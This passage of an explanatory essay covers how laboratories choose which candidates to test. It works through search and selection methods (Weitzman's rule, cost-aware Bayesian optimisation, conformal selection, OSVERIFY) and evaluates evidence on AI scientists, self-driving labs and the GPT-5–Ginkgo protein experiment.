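In the original example, this limit is $10,000 × (0.80 − 0.0575), or $7,425, so the filter's accuracy matters much more than its price. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 1% would be worth it even if it raised the filter's price from $10 to $400 per candidate.

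The filter also rejects one in five working candidates. Finding the 20 it rejected would mean testing all 9,425 rejects, at a cost of about $4.7 million per success, so generating and filtering new candidates is cheaper. That isn't possible if the pool is fixed. Someone searching a list of 2,300 approved drugs for a new use can't generate more of them, and at the same base rate the filter would reject about five of the 23 that work.

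### Weitzman's rule for the order of tests

The filter treats all candidates that pass as equally promising. Usually some are more likely to work, some would be worth more if they did, and some are cheaper to test. The economist Martin Weitzman worked out the best order for testing options like these in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). He imagined closed boxes, each with a known cost to open and a prize whose size is uncertain but has known odds. The searcher opens one box at a time, can stop at any point, and keeps only the best prize found.

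Weitzman gave each box a *reservation value*, *z*, which is the solution to

cost of opening the box = expected value of max(prize − *z*, 0)

If the searcher already has a prize worth exactly *z*, opening the box would just break even. The best strategy has three steps:

1. Calculate *z* for every box.
2. Open the box with the highest *z*.
3. Stop once the best prize found is worth at least as much as the highest *z* among the unopened boxes. Otherwise return to step 2.

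For a candidate that either works, with probability *p* and value *V*, or is worth nothing, the equation gives *z* = *V* − *c*/*p*, where *c* is the cost of the test. When generation is free, *c*/*p* is the cost per confirmed success. If *V* is the same for all candidates, the laboratory should start with the one that has the lowest cost per success and shouldn't test any whose cost per success is higher than *V*.

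The order is less obvious when the values differ. Suppose that each test costs $1 million. Drug A has a 60% chance of being worth $10 million, and drug B has a 25% chance of being worth $20 million. If the company could test only one, A would be better, with an expected profit of $5 million against $4 million. But B has the higher reservation value, $16 million against $8.3 million, so B should go first. Testing B first, and A only if B fails, has an expected profit of $7.75 million. Testing A first, and B only if A fails, has an expected profit of $6.6 million.

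Weitzman's proof needs several conditions that drug companies often don't meet. The odds have to be known, and the boxes have to be independent, so that opening one reveals nothing about the others. Two drugs aimed at the same protein aren't independent, because if one fails in patients, the other probably will too. The searcher also opens boxes one at a time, which is quick if a test takes an hour but could take decades with clinical trials. Companies with several promising drugs therefore test some of them in parallel, even though they may pay for trials they would have avoided by following the rule.

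### Bayesian optimisation with unequal test costs

Bayesian optimisation uses the similarities between candidates that Weitzman's rule leaves out. A statistical model, often a Gaussian process, gives each untested candidate a predicted value μ and an uncertainty σ. Testing one candidate changes the predictions for similar ones. The laboratory fits the model to its results so far, calculates which test is expected to be most useful, runs it, and fits the model again.

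A common measure of what a test has to offer is *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a candidate will beat the best result so far, counting zero if it doesn't. If the best result is *b* and the prediction follows a bell curve,

expected improvement = (μ − *b*) × Φ(*d*) + σ × φ(*d*), where *d* = (μ − *b*) / σ

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at *d* and Φ is the area under it to the left of *d*.

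For example, a chemist's best catalyst so far gives a yield of 60%. The model predicts 60% for catalyst A, with an uncertainty of 5 percentage points, and 55% for catalyst B, with an uncertainty of 15. The expected improvement over the current best is 2.0 points for A and 3.8 for B, so B is the better choice if the tests cost the same. B's larger uncertainty gives it more chance of a very high yield, and any yield below 60%, however low, leaves the chemist's current best unchanged.

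The simplest way to account for testing costs is to divide each candidate's expected improvement by the cost of testing it. Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012) did the same with computing time when tuning machine learning models, using expected improvement per second. If testing A costs $1,000 and testing B costs $3,000, A ranks higher, with an expected improvement of 2.0 points per $1,000 against 1.3 for B.

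This ratio can favour cheap tests that are nearly pointless. A $10 test with an expected improvement of 0.03 points ranks above both catalysts, at 3 points per $1,000, and a laboratory with many such tests might never run the ones that could produce a large gain. Xie, Astudillo and colleagues (2024) addressed this by adapting Weitzman's reservation values to Bayesian optimisation. Weitzman's proof that testing in order of reservation value is optimal doesn't apply there, because the candidates aren't independent.

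The laboratory can use the same approach to choose between tests of different accuracy. If a substitute test has a correlation of *r* with the true value, the change in the prediction after the test has a standard deviation of *r* × σ instead of σ. The laboratory can replace σ with *r* × σ in the formula, divide the result by the price of the test, and choose the best combination of candidate and test.

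For a candidate predicted to be one σ worse than the current best, the decisive test has an expected improvement of 0.083σ. A substitute test with an *r* of 0.5 has an expected improvement of only 0.0042σ, because it is unlikely to move the prediction past the current best. By this measure, the substitute is worth running only if it costs less than a twentieth as much as the decisive test.

But this calculation undervalues substitute tests because it covers only one step, as if the laboratory had to choose a winner immediately after the test. It leaves out savings like the filter's, which came from the decisive tests that the laboratory no longer had to run. Methods that plan several steps ahead can include these savings, but they need much more computation and depend more heavily on the model being right.

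### Limiting false leads with conformal selection

A laboratory handing a shortlist to someone else may care more about how many candidates on it will fail than about finding the single best one. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2023) introduced conformal selection, which limits the expected share of false leads on the list. The limit holds for any scoring method, though a poor one will usually produce a short or empty list.

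The method needs *n* calibration candidates that have already been through the decisive test, and *m* new ones that have only a score. The laboratory first chooses the largest share of false leads it will accept, *q*, and then:

1. It gives each new candidate a p-value, (1 + the number of failing calibration candidates that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1). A small p-value means that failures rarely score this well.
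2. It ranks the new candidates from the smallest p-value to the largest.
3. It finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most *q* × *k* / *m*, and shortlists the first *k* candidates. This step is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method in statistics.

Suppose a laboratory has 999 calibration candidates and 1,000 new ones, about 5% of which work, and will accept a shortlist in which 20% of the candidates fail. It can shortlist 40 new candidates if the 40th has a p-value of at most 0.008, which means that no more than seven failing calibration candidates scored at least as high as that candidate. If about seven failures in the first thousand scored this well, about the same number should in the second thousand, and even eight failures among the 40 would be only 20%.

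The limit holds if the calibration and new candidates are *exchangeable*, meaning they come from the same population and are statistically indistinguishable. The laboratory must also fix the scoring method without using the calibration results. Even then, the 20% limit applies to the average over many shortlists, so any one list can exceed it.

Exchangeability is hard to achieve in drug discovery. Companies mostly test the candidates they already think are good, so the failures on record aren't typical of a new batch. A generator trained to raise the score also produces unusual candidates, for the reasons given in the previous section, so the old failures are a poor guide to how often the new ones will score well but fail. Statisticians can reweight the calibration candidates to correct for differences from the new ones, but only if they know what those differences are. If the calibration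 results come from a mouse study, the guarantee covers only how candidates perform in mice.

The method also needs many decisive tests. With only 99 calibration candidates, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, so the shortest non-empty list the laboratory in the example could produce would have 50 candidates. At a base rate of 1%, only about ten of the 1,000 new candidates would work, so a list of 50 couldn't be 80% genuine, and the method would usually return an empty list. At $10,000 per test, testing the full set of 999 would cost about $10 million, which makes sense only if the laboratory can reuse the set for many batches.

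### OSVERIFY and the cost of rejecting a valid solution

Conformal selection limits the false leads on a shortlist, but it can miss any number of working candidates. Where successes are rare, people may prefer to limit the share they miss. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, October 2026) describes OSVERIFY, a filter for mathematical solutions that experts would otherwise have to read. The user limits the share of valid solutions that the filter may wrongly reject, and the filter then rejects as many invalid ones as it can.

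A language model that gives a verdict on a whole proof has to search for errors and judge them at the same time. OSVERIFY separates these tasks. One set of prompts divides the solution into parts and looks for possible errors in the whole and in each part. A second set judges each suspected error 16 times, deciding whether it is real and whether it invalidates the solution. For each error, OSVERIFY calculates the share of judgments in which both answers are yes. The highest share is the solution's score, and OSVERIFY rejects the solution if this score reaches a threshold.

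Nie and colleagues compared this with simple voting, in which the same model judges the whole solution 16 times. These are the results for the open model gpt-oss-120b when the filter could reject at most 5% of valid solutions:

| Benchmark | Invalid solutions | Valid solutions | Invalid ones rejected by voting | By OSVERIFY | By OSVERIFY after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 58 | 50 | 38% | 70% | 90% |
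| Hard2Verify | 163 | 37 | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 59 | 35 | 36% | 58% | 62% |

On average, experts had 46% fewer invalid solutions to read with OSVERIFY than with voting, and 57% fewer after the team trained the part that judges errors.

About half of the Putnam100 solutions are valid, a much larger share than in the situation the filter is meant for. If only 1% were valid and the error rates stayed the same, an expert using voting as the filter would have to read about 65 solutions to find each valid one, compared with about 32 using OSVERIFY and 12 using the trained version.

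The main results probably overstate how well the method works because the team chose each threshold on the same solutions it used for the evaluation. In a fairer test, the team set the threshold using 100 other valid Putnam solutions. OSVERIFY then rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and two of the 50 valid ones, while voting with a threshold set in the same way rejected none. Rejecting two of 50 valid solutions is within the 5% limit, but with so few solutions the true rate could be as high as 14%.

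Nie and colleagues also used OSVERIFY with stronger models to review 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. It found mistakes in every one, and experts confirmed them, but the main conclusions still held after the corrections. A filter that rejected every paper with a mistake would have discarded all 11, so it is important that the second stage separates fatal errors from repairable ones.

This works for proofs because any mistake is in the text, but a drug proposal can be free of errors even if the molecule is toxic.

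### Do AI systems choose better candidates?

These methods help a laboratory choose among the candidates it has. A better generator could save just as much by producing a larger share of candidates that work. Several teams have reported how often ideas from AI systems turned out to work.

*AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compares the targets chosen by Co-Scientist and Gary Peltz rather than individual drugs, which differs slightly from Google DeepMind's summary. Co-Scientist proposed three types of protein that affect which genes are active, and the team tested five drugs that block them. The drug for one type was toxic and didn't reduce scarring. The drug for another type worked, as did all three drugs for the third. Peltz chose two other targets, and the one drug tested for each failed.

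Four of the five drugs used to test the AI's hypotheses worked, while neither of the two used to test Peltz's did, but three of the four successes tested the same idea. Counted by target, two of the AI's three worked and neither of Peltz's two did. Human experts had selected the AI's three hypotheses from the system's top-ranked ones. Peltz was the only human competitor, and nobody tested randomly chosen targets of the same kind to find out how often those would work.

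Prior evidence doesn't clearly explain the difference. One of Co-Scientist's successful drugs, the cancer drug vorinostat, had already reduced liver scarring in rodents. Drugs against one of Peltz's targets had too, but that target failed in the human cells.

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2026) reports two more rounds of tests, both on acute myeloid leukaemia. In the first, cancer specialists chose five drugs from the system's top 30, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells. In the second, the system had to propose drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer, and one of three, KIRA6, worked. It was 18 times as potent against one line of leukaemia cells as against a line of non-cancerous cells. But two of the other three leukaemia lines were less sensitive to it than the non-cancerous cells, so whether it counts as a success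 depends on which cells are used.

Most of the evidence for Co-Scientist's ranking comes from judgements instead of experiments. The system ranks its own hypotheses through tournaments of debates, and their ratings rise the longer it runs. This shows that later hypotheses win more debates, but not that more of them are true. In a blind comparison on 11 research problems, experts ranked the outputs of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, but at 2.36 it was close to the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

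FutureHouse, a non-profit AI laboratory, built a similar system called Robin. Blekhman reports in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that Robin identified a possible treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. One promising drug can't show whether Robin raised the base rate, since that requires a comparison with drugs it ranked lower. A reader commenting on the essay points out that the developers checked Robin's ranking for consistency and for agreement with expert preferences, and suggests including two or three lower-ranked drugs in each screen.

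Testing a few lower-ranked drugs in each screen is a good idea, but it would take many screens to learn whether they succeed less often. If highly ranked drugs succeeded 40% of the time and lower-ranked ones 20% of the time, detecting the difference reliably would take about 80 of each. With three lower-ranked drugs per screen, that would require about 27 screens.

AI research offers larger numbers because its experiments run on computers. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) cites DeepScientist, a system that generated about 5,000 ideas, of which 21 led to genuine innovations. That is 0.4% of all the ideas, but DeepScientist's developers report testing only about 1,100 of them, so about 1.9% of the tested ideas succeeded. The base rate, meaning the share of all 5,000 that would succeed if tested, is probably lower than 1.9% because the system chose which ideas to test.

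The success rate also depends on what counts as success. The Jr. AI Scientist team wanted only one idea that improved on each existing paper, and generated about ten ideas per paper to find it. *CodeScientist* (2025) describes a system that tested 50 ideas and made six discoveries that experts accepted as sound and at least slightly new. This suggests a success rate of 12%, but the developers had picked those 50 ideas by hand from a larger set to save money. They rightly decline to say what share of the system's ideas would succeed.

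| System | Tested | Succeeded | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, liver scarring | 3 targets | 2 | 2 targets chosen by one scientist |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia, any drug | 5 drugs | 3 | None |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia, new uses only | 3 drugs | 1 | None |
| CodeScientist | 50 hand-picked ideas | 6 | None |
| DeepScientist | about 1,100 ideas | 21 | None |

None of these results shows that AI raises the base rate. The Co-Scientist results are encouraging and consistent with that view, but we could also see them if many drugs affect cells in a dish and a well-read person could have found several of them. When tests are run in cells or software, adding a few random candidates for comparison would cost little, so it is surprising that this isn't routine.

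### Markets for laboratory time

This section has so far considered one laboratory deciding how to spend one budget. In a September 2026 proposal, Tomašev and colleagues consider many AI agents that work for different institutions and compete for the same instruments, materials and funds. They propose that the agents trade in markets, partly because grant committees work too slowly for the agents.

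In one proposed scheme, an agent first registers an idea to prove that the idea is its own. Other agents then bet on whether the idea is sound and feasible, and the odds are used to estimate its chance of success. A laboratory can buy the right to test the idea, and if the test succeeds, the originator automatically receives a share of the proceeds. Some evidence supports the betting stage, since betting markets on whether published experiments will replicate have predicted the outcomes fairly well.

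Tomašev and colleagues suggest allocating laboratory time through combinatorial auctions, in which agents bid on whole packages and either get everything in the package or pay nothing. If an agent had to bid separately for everything it needs, it might win an hour on a spectrometer but lose the bid for the chemicals it meant to measure.

Information is harder to sell than instrument time. Tomašev and colleagues would like the price of data to reflect how much it reduces the buyer's uncertainty, but concede this is notoriously hard to work out in advance. Suppose one company has already run the $10,000 test from the filter example and another is considering the same candidate. The result is worth up to $10,000 to the second company if it was about to run the test, and perhaps nothing if it was going to drop the candidate anyway. The seller doesn't know what the buyer was planning, and the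 buyer has a reason not to reveal it.

The economist Kenneth Arrow described a more basic problem, which is that buyers can't judge what information is worth until they see it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. The problem is especially acute for failed experiments, because an offer to sell proof that a molecule doesn't work already reveals the result. But other laboratories need to know about failures to avoid repeating tests, and conformal selection can't work without them.

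Tomašev and colleagues suggest a registry in which laboratories record coded descriptions of their experiments. An agent planning the same experiment would learn that someone had already done it, but would have to pay for the result. The match alone would be some evidence that the experiment failed, because a laboratory would often have published or patented a success. Paying for failures gives laboratories an incentive to produce worthless ones, so sellers would have to put down a deposit that they lose if an audit finds that they faked data or ran experiments only to collect fees.

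Scarce tests also cause a problem at the betting stage, because a bet on whether an idea works can only pay out if someone tests the idea. If laboratories test only the ideas with the best odds, an agent that correctly spots an underrated idea may never collect, so it has little reason to bet on it. Reserving some laboratory time for randomly chosen ideas would settle some of those bets and provide the comparison group that the studies of AI-chosen drugs lack.

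The proposal is untested, and simpler arrangements might provide some of the same benefits. Google DeepMind recommends that public research bodies rent bench space and instrument time to researchers with computer predictions to check. This needs only a price list and a booking system, although those bodies would still have to decide whose predictions to test first when time is short.

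## How self-driving laboratories work and how much they save

In a *self-driving laboratory*, software chooses each experiment, robots run it, and the result guides the next choice. In *Science acceleration and accessibility with self-driving labs*, Canty, Bennett and colleagues say these laboratories aim to make research more efficient and use less material.

These laboratories can lower the cost per confirmed success in two ways. By choosing candidates better, they can find one that works in fewer tests, which has the same effect as a higher base rate. They can also use robots and miniature equipment to lower the cost of each test. Announcements often combine these improvements in a single figure for speed, although they come from different parts of the laboratory and a laboratory can achieve one without the other.

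### One cycle in a quantum dot laboratory

Quantum dots are crystals a few nanometres across whose size determines the colour they glow. A laboratory at North Carolina State University makes them by pumping solutions of cadmium and selenium through a thin heated tube, where the crystals grow. Software controls six settings: how much to dilute each solution, the ratio of one solution to the other, two temperatures, and the *residence time* (how long the liquid spends in the tube).

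Delgado-Licona, Alsaiari and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-driven data intensification to accelerate autonomous inorganic materials discovery*, describe how the laboratory searches for a recipe that produces a particular colour:

1. Choose: a statistical model predicts the colour for every combination of settings, and the software picks the one with the highest expected improvement. In the fifth and tenth experiments it picks the best predicted result instead.
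2. Translate: the software converts the settings into a flow rate for each pump and a target for each heater, and saves them in a file that the control program reads.
3. Prepare: the pumps flush the tube with solvent until both temperatures are within 1 °C of their targets, then send in the cadmium and selenium.
4. Measure: once the flow has settled, a spectrometer records the light that the dots absorb and emit.
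5. Interpret: a script finds the wavelength at which the dots glow most strongly and the width of that peak. A narrow peak means a purer colour.
6. Update: the model takes in the new result, and the cycle starts again.

The team allowed ten experiments per colour. People chose the colours, the limits on each setting, and how much a wrong wavelength should count compared with a wide peak. They also prepared the solutions for the pumps. *Intelligent Flow Chemistry* (Alsaiari, 2025), a master's thesis on the same system, reports that the cadmium solution needs an hour under vacuum at 150 °C and another under nitrogen at 190 °C, and that the selenium solution needs stirring overnight. Someone then has to load both into the machine.

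The amount of work people do varies between laboratories. At the A-Lab, for example, people interpreted the X-ray patterns that the software couldn't fit.

High-throughput screening also uses robots to run large numbers of tests, but it follows a fixed plan regardless of the results. A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory for hire. Customers send it instructions over the internet, so how well the tests are chosen depends on them. Either kind of laboratory can become self-driving if software uses each batch of results to choose the next tests.

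### Measures of speed and savings

Laboratories report their performance in several ways, and each leaves out something that a buyer would want to know:

| Measure | Definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration factor | Tests a reference method needs to reach a target, divided by tests the laboratory needs | The price of a test |
| Enhancement factor | The laboratory's best result after a given number of tests, divided by the reference method's best after the same number | Whether the better result is worth anything |
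| Throughput | Candidates tested per unit of time | Whether they were worth testing |
| Unattended running time | How long the laboratory works before a person has to step in | The work people do beforehand |
| Material per test | Chemicals used, divided by the number of tests | How much each test reveals |

Researchers at NC State have proposed a standard set of figures for every self-driving laboratory to report. These include how precise its experiments are, how much material they use, and how efficiently it searches compared with a baseline such as random sampling.

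The acceleration factor depends heavily on the target. Someone who tests recipes at random has an even chance of finding one in the top 1% within 69 tests, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. If a self-driving laboratory needs 12 tests, its acceleration factor is about 6. For a recipe in the top 0.1%, random testing needs 693 tests. If the same laboratory needs 20, its factor is about 35, even though its software and robots are no better.

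The enhancement factor has a different weakness: it depends on the scale's zero point. If a laboratory finds a material that melts at 100 °C and random testing finds one that melts at 50 °C, the enhancement factor is 2. In kelvin, the same temperatures are 373 and 323, and the factor is 1.15.

### What the published benchmarks found

The most thorough review of these figures is by Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*. They found 111 papers on self-driving laboratories, of which only 40% compared the laboratory's performance with anything. The review lists 33 acceleration factors, ranging from 1.3 to 100 with a median of 6. Grouping them by reference method gives very different medians:

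| Reference method | Reported values | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 19 | 5 | 2 to 100 |
| Evenly spaced samples | 6 | 35 | 2.5 to 61 |
| Another algorithm | 6 | 6.5 | 1.4 to 20 |
| Comparisons involving people | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 in both |

The evenly spaced samples are either a grid or a Latin hypercube, a random sample spread evenly across the range of each setting. Researchers have to fix the size of such a sample in advance, and may then count every test in it toward the reference method's total. One laboratory that designed tough plastic structures used a grid of 600 designs and tested each three times, for 1,800 tests in total. The laboratory's acceleration factor was 18 when the target was the best result from the grid, and 56 when the target was the best result the software achieved within a time limit.

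The same laboratory had an enhancement factor of only 1.2. Its software could match the grid with far fewer tests, but couldn't find a much tougher structure than the grid could. The reduction in tests matters more to a company if tests are expensive, and the enhancement factor matters more if it needs a better product.

One of the highest reported acceleration factors, 37.5, seems to depend on leaving out the training experiments. A laboratory called Smart Dope, which also makes quantum dots, ran 150 evenly spread experiments to train its model. Its software then found a better material than any of those had produced within four more experiments. The factor of 37.5 is exactly 150 divided by 4, but the software had learned from the first 150 experiments, so reaching its result took 154 in all. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the laboratory needed fewer tests.

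Most of the 33 values also come from simulated campaigns, and only seven compare two series of physical experiments. In 19 cases the researchers replayed old experiments, with the software choosing from existing data, and in the remaining seven they used a computer model. The highest value, 100, comes from a laboratory for metal films, whose software needed 100 simulated tests to match 10,000 random ones. Replaying old data requires no new experiments, so researchers can repeat the comparison many times, but it limits the search to recipes that somebody once thought worth trying.

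Adesiji and colleagues found that acceleration tends to increase with the number of settings, which makes sense because a grid with five levels per setting needs 625 tests for four settings and almost two million for nine. They also found that the enhancement factor peaks at about 10 to 20 tests per setting. It then declines as random search catches up, because the order of the tests stops mattering once a laboratory has tried most of the possibilities.

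An experienced chemist is a fairer reference than random search, but few studies include one. In one of the two comparisons in the table, people needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for a synthesis, and the software needed ten. Another study, which reported no acceleration factor, compared 50 expert chemists with an optimiser on a reaction with ten settings, using data from earlier experiments. After five experiments, the chemists' yields were 15% higher than the optimiser's. The optimiser overtook them by the fifteenth experiment, and within 50 it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did.

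The chemists presumably started well because they already knew some chemistry, while the optimiser had to learn from its own results. A company that can afford only five tests should probably have a chemist choose them. The optimiser is most useful when tests are cheap enough to run dozens, although people most want to save on tests when each one is expensive.

### Ten times more data from a continuous flow

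The latest version of the quantum dot laboratory reduces the time each measurement takes rather than the number of tests. Flow laboratories used to let the flow settle before taking a single measurement. In *Speeding Up “Self-Driving” Labs*, an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, Milad Abolhasani, who leads the NC State group, says that a ten-minute reaction meant waiting 20 to 30 minutes for each measurement.

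His team now varies the flow continuously and takes measurements throughout. The pumps gradually slow down, so each portion of liquid spends a little longer in the tube than the one before it. The spectrometer records how the dots change as the time in the tube increases from 1 to about 8.5 minutes.

The software has to calculate how long each portion of liquid spent in the tube. At the start, the pumps run at a speed that corresponds to a residence time of one minute, and this rises by 0.6 minutes every minute. After ten minutes, the pump setting corresponds to seven minutes. But the liquid reaching the sensor entered the tube earlier, when the flow was faster, so its calculated residence time is 4.65 minutes. A conventional measurement at that residence time would take 18.6 minutes and 4.5 mL of liquid. The whole run takes about 20 minutes and 4.8 mL, so the laboratory gets a full curve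 with roughly the time and liquid needed to measure one point conventionally.

Delgado-Licona and colleagues trained their model on 15 of these runs. Readings at half-minute steps of residence time gave them 234 data points, which took 360 minutes and 67 mL of liquid to collect. They estimate that conventional measurements of the same points would have taken 4,414 minutes and 1,046 mL, about 12 times as long and 16 times as much liquid. This estimate assumes that the flow settles after four residence times.

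NC State's *Researchers Hit ‘Fast Forward’ on Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* (2025) describes this as "at least 10 times more data". That is correct for the number of measurements, but the amount of information grows much less. Only the residence time changes within a run, while the temperatures and the mixture stay the same, so the 234 points cover only 15 combinations of the other five settings. The spectrometer could supply about 13,700 points per run, but those would still cover the same 15 combinations.

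The faster measurements are also less accurate. In 21 comparisons, the wavelength from a continuous run typically differed from the conventional one by 4.1 nanometres, while repeats of a conventional measurement varied by about 1.2 nanometres. The error is small compared with the dots' wavelength range of about 100 nanometres. But noise slows a search, and in the simulations by Adesiji and colleagues it did so most when the best recipes occupied a small part of the search space. A laboratory may therefore need more measurements, which would offset some of the saving on each one.

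For the final search, the laboratory went back to conventional measurements. NC State reports that it identified the best candidates "on the very first try after training", but in the paper's data the first attempts at the four target colours missed by 1.6 to 4.3 nanometres. Later attempts came within one nanometre of every target. The first attempts were still good for a model trained on 15 runs.

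### GPT-5 and Ginkgo's automated biology laboratory

Some proteins are easier to make without living cells. A technician breaks open bacteria, keeps the liquid (the lysate) that contains their protein-making machinery, and adds DNA for the desired protein along with salts, sugars, amino acids and other ingredients. The ingredients affect one another, so the best mixture is hard to find.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI and the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks tried to minimize the ingredient cost per gram of making a fluorescent protein. OpenAI's language model GPT-5 designed the experiments, and Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston ran them.

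GPT-5 designed plates in batches, and each plate had 384 tiny wells. A plate tested 78 mixtures in four wells each, and the remaining wells held controls and samples of known concentration. A program checked that the volumes in every design fitted, the ingredients were in stock and the controls were in place. Ginkgo's software converted the approved designs into instructions for the robots, which filled the wells, usually incubated them for 20 hours, and measured how brightly they glowed. GPT-5 then analysed the results, wrote a notebook entry and designed more plates.

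The program that checked the designs was a small output gate. It rejected enough of them that the team had GPT-5 generate twice as many as needed. Only two of the 480 plates that passed had fundamental flaws. In one, GPT-5 had overfilled the wells to fit extra ingredients. In the other, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in the wells. The check needed few resources because it covered only whether the robots could run an experiment. Testing whether a mixture made any protein still took several wells and most of a day.

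The laboratory tested nearly 30,000 mixtures on 480 plates, in six rounds over six months. The best mixture produced protein at $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 that a team led by Olsen had reported in 2025. It cost about 23% less per litre and produced 27% more protein per litre.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the results measurable but the limitations significant, which seems fair. It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from GPT-5. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of Olsen's mixture, and Ginkgo's standard protocol used less of both in every well. The paper's figures imply that about five sixths of the saving per litre came from lysate and DNA, and only one sixth from the ingredients GPT-5 could vary. GPT-5 may still deserve credit for finding mixtures that produced more protein with less of the expensive components.

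After the third round, Ginkgo's staff improved the lysate and switched to a different DNA design, and the team gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and Olsen's paper. Performance jumped in the next round, and any of these changes could have caused the jump. During the project, staff also prepared and loaded the ingredients, wrote the robots' protocols, and replaced stock solutions that were forming solids.

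The headline result comes from retests of the best mixtures, which Ginkgo's staff did by hand in 2 mL tubes instead of the robots' plates. They used tubes because Olsen's team had, and tubes give higher yields than small wells, probably because more oxygen gets in. The plate tests were only a rough guide to results in tubes, since the mixture that was cheapest in tubes had the lowest plate yield of the six finalists. The team also took Olsen's yield from the published paper instead of making that mixture alongside its own, so some of the difference could be due to better lysate or technique.

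The project has no acceleration factor because it had no reference campaign. Its best mixtures together used 22 adjustable ingredients. If the pattern in the benchmarking review holds here, choosing tests cleverly helps most in the first 220 to 440 tests, or 10 to 20 per ingredient. This project ran nearly 30,000, and random search might have done quite well by then.

The team compared ways of choosing among GPT-5's designs. In the first three rounds, another language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored each design. Good mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and later rounds without scoring also improved. This evidence is weak, but it doesn't support replacing the experiment with a language model's opinion.

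All the measurements come from the two companies, and Ginkgo Bioworks notes in its announcement that the paper had not been peer reviewed. Ginkgo sells the improved mixture, so other laboratories can check the yield themselves. They should also test it on the proteins they need, because when the team used one of its best mixtures to make twelve other proteins, only six reached a level visible in a standard test.

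### Fewer tests and cheaper tests

Software and robots each cut the cost of testing by some factor, and those factors multiply, but using one reduces the dollars the other saves. Suppose a chemist testing recipes at random needs 60 tests at $100 each, software cuts the number of tests by a factor of six, and robots halve the price of a test. Together they cut the total from $6,000 to $500. Robots save $3,000 without the software but $500 with it, and the software saves $5,000 without robots but $2,500 with them.

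| | Tests | Price per test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist, random order | 60 | $100 | $6,000 |
| Robots, random order | 60 | $50 | $3,000 |
| Chemist, software chooses | 10 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Robots, software chooses | 10 | $50 | $500 |

Most of the saving comes from the software, whose suggestions a chemist can follow by hand. Robots save $3,000 per search when tests are run in random order, but only $500 once the software has reduced the number of tests. If the robots cost $1 million to install, they pay for themselves after about 330 random searches or 2,000 software-guided ones. A laboratory that does a few small searches a year should probably buy only the software.

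The factor of six is also optimistic if the chemist is competent. With a factor of 1.3, as in the comparisons involving people, software would save less than a quarter of the tests.

Acceleration factors leave out the cost of building a laboratory. Adesiji and colleagues point out that the factors often also leave out the experiments needed to develop the laboratory and to choose the range of each setting. These costs are easier to justify when spread over many searches, which favours laboratories that work on the same kind of problem for years.

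Smith and colleagues say that reagents and disposable supplies dominate the running costs of autonomous laboratories, and that staff costs matter less, so robots save money mainly by using smaller amounts. At the prices in the paper, the ingredients for one 20-microlitre reaction with the best mixture cost less than three cents. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that the bottleneck in much of life science is iteration, and that autonomous laboratories remove it. They can do so when a test is this small and takes a day. If a single decisive test costs $50,000, cutting the number of tests from 60 to ten saves $2.5 million, and whether a robot or a person runs them makes little difference.

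Governments pay for some of this work. Grants from the US National Science Foundation and a University of North Carolina programme supported the quantum dot laboratory, and the foundation and the Army Research Office helped fund the review by Adesiji and colleagues. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025, aims to connect the department's supercomputers and data with robotic laboratories. In Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds projects to build "AI scientists" that plan and run experiments. Public funders could make a reference campaign a condition of such grants. This would add somewhat to the cost of each project but show how many tests the software saves.

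## What limits throughput once the laboratory is automated

Buying a second robot doubles a laboratory's throughput but leaves its latency unchanged. More robots at Ginkgo would have filled more plates, but each plate would still have needed 20 hours of incubation.

Extra throughput can shorten a search only if the tests don't depend on each other. Suppose software needs 60 tests to find a good recipe, each test takes a day, and every result guides the next choice. One robot takes 60 days. Six robots could run 60 tests in ten days, but the software would have to choose each batch of six before any of that batch's results were available, so it would probably need more than 60 tests. With 60 robots the search takes a day, but no result can guide the choice of another test.

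### Amdahl's law applied to time

Amdahl's law, which earlier limited how much money cheap generation can save, works the same way for time. If a fraction *f* of a project's time goes *k* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *k*)

In a ten-month project with three months of laboratory work, *f* is 0.3. Robots that work ten times as fast would cut the laboratory work to nine days and the whole project to 7.3 months, making it 1.37 times as fast. Infinitely fast robots would cut the project to seven months, making it 1.43 times as fast.

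Blekhman applies the law to AI. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project, doing both a hundred times faster shortens it by less than 5%. The 5% is only an illustration, but the list of slower steps is convincing. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and ethics committees, contracts and peer review add further delays.

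Amdahl's law limits how much a laboratory gains from faster thinking, but it assumes that the other steps stay the same. I expect an AI developer would object to that assumption, because a better hypothesis can make some of those steps unnecessary. If a project normally needs four rounds of experiments and good hypotheses reduce that to two, it takes half as long, however slow each round is.

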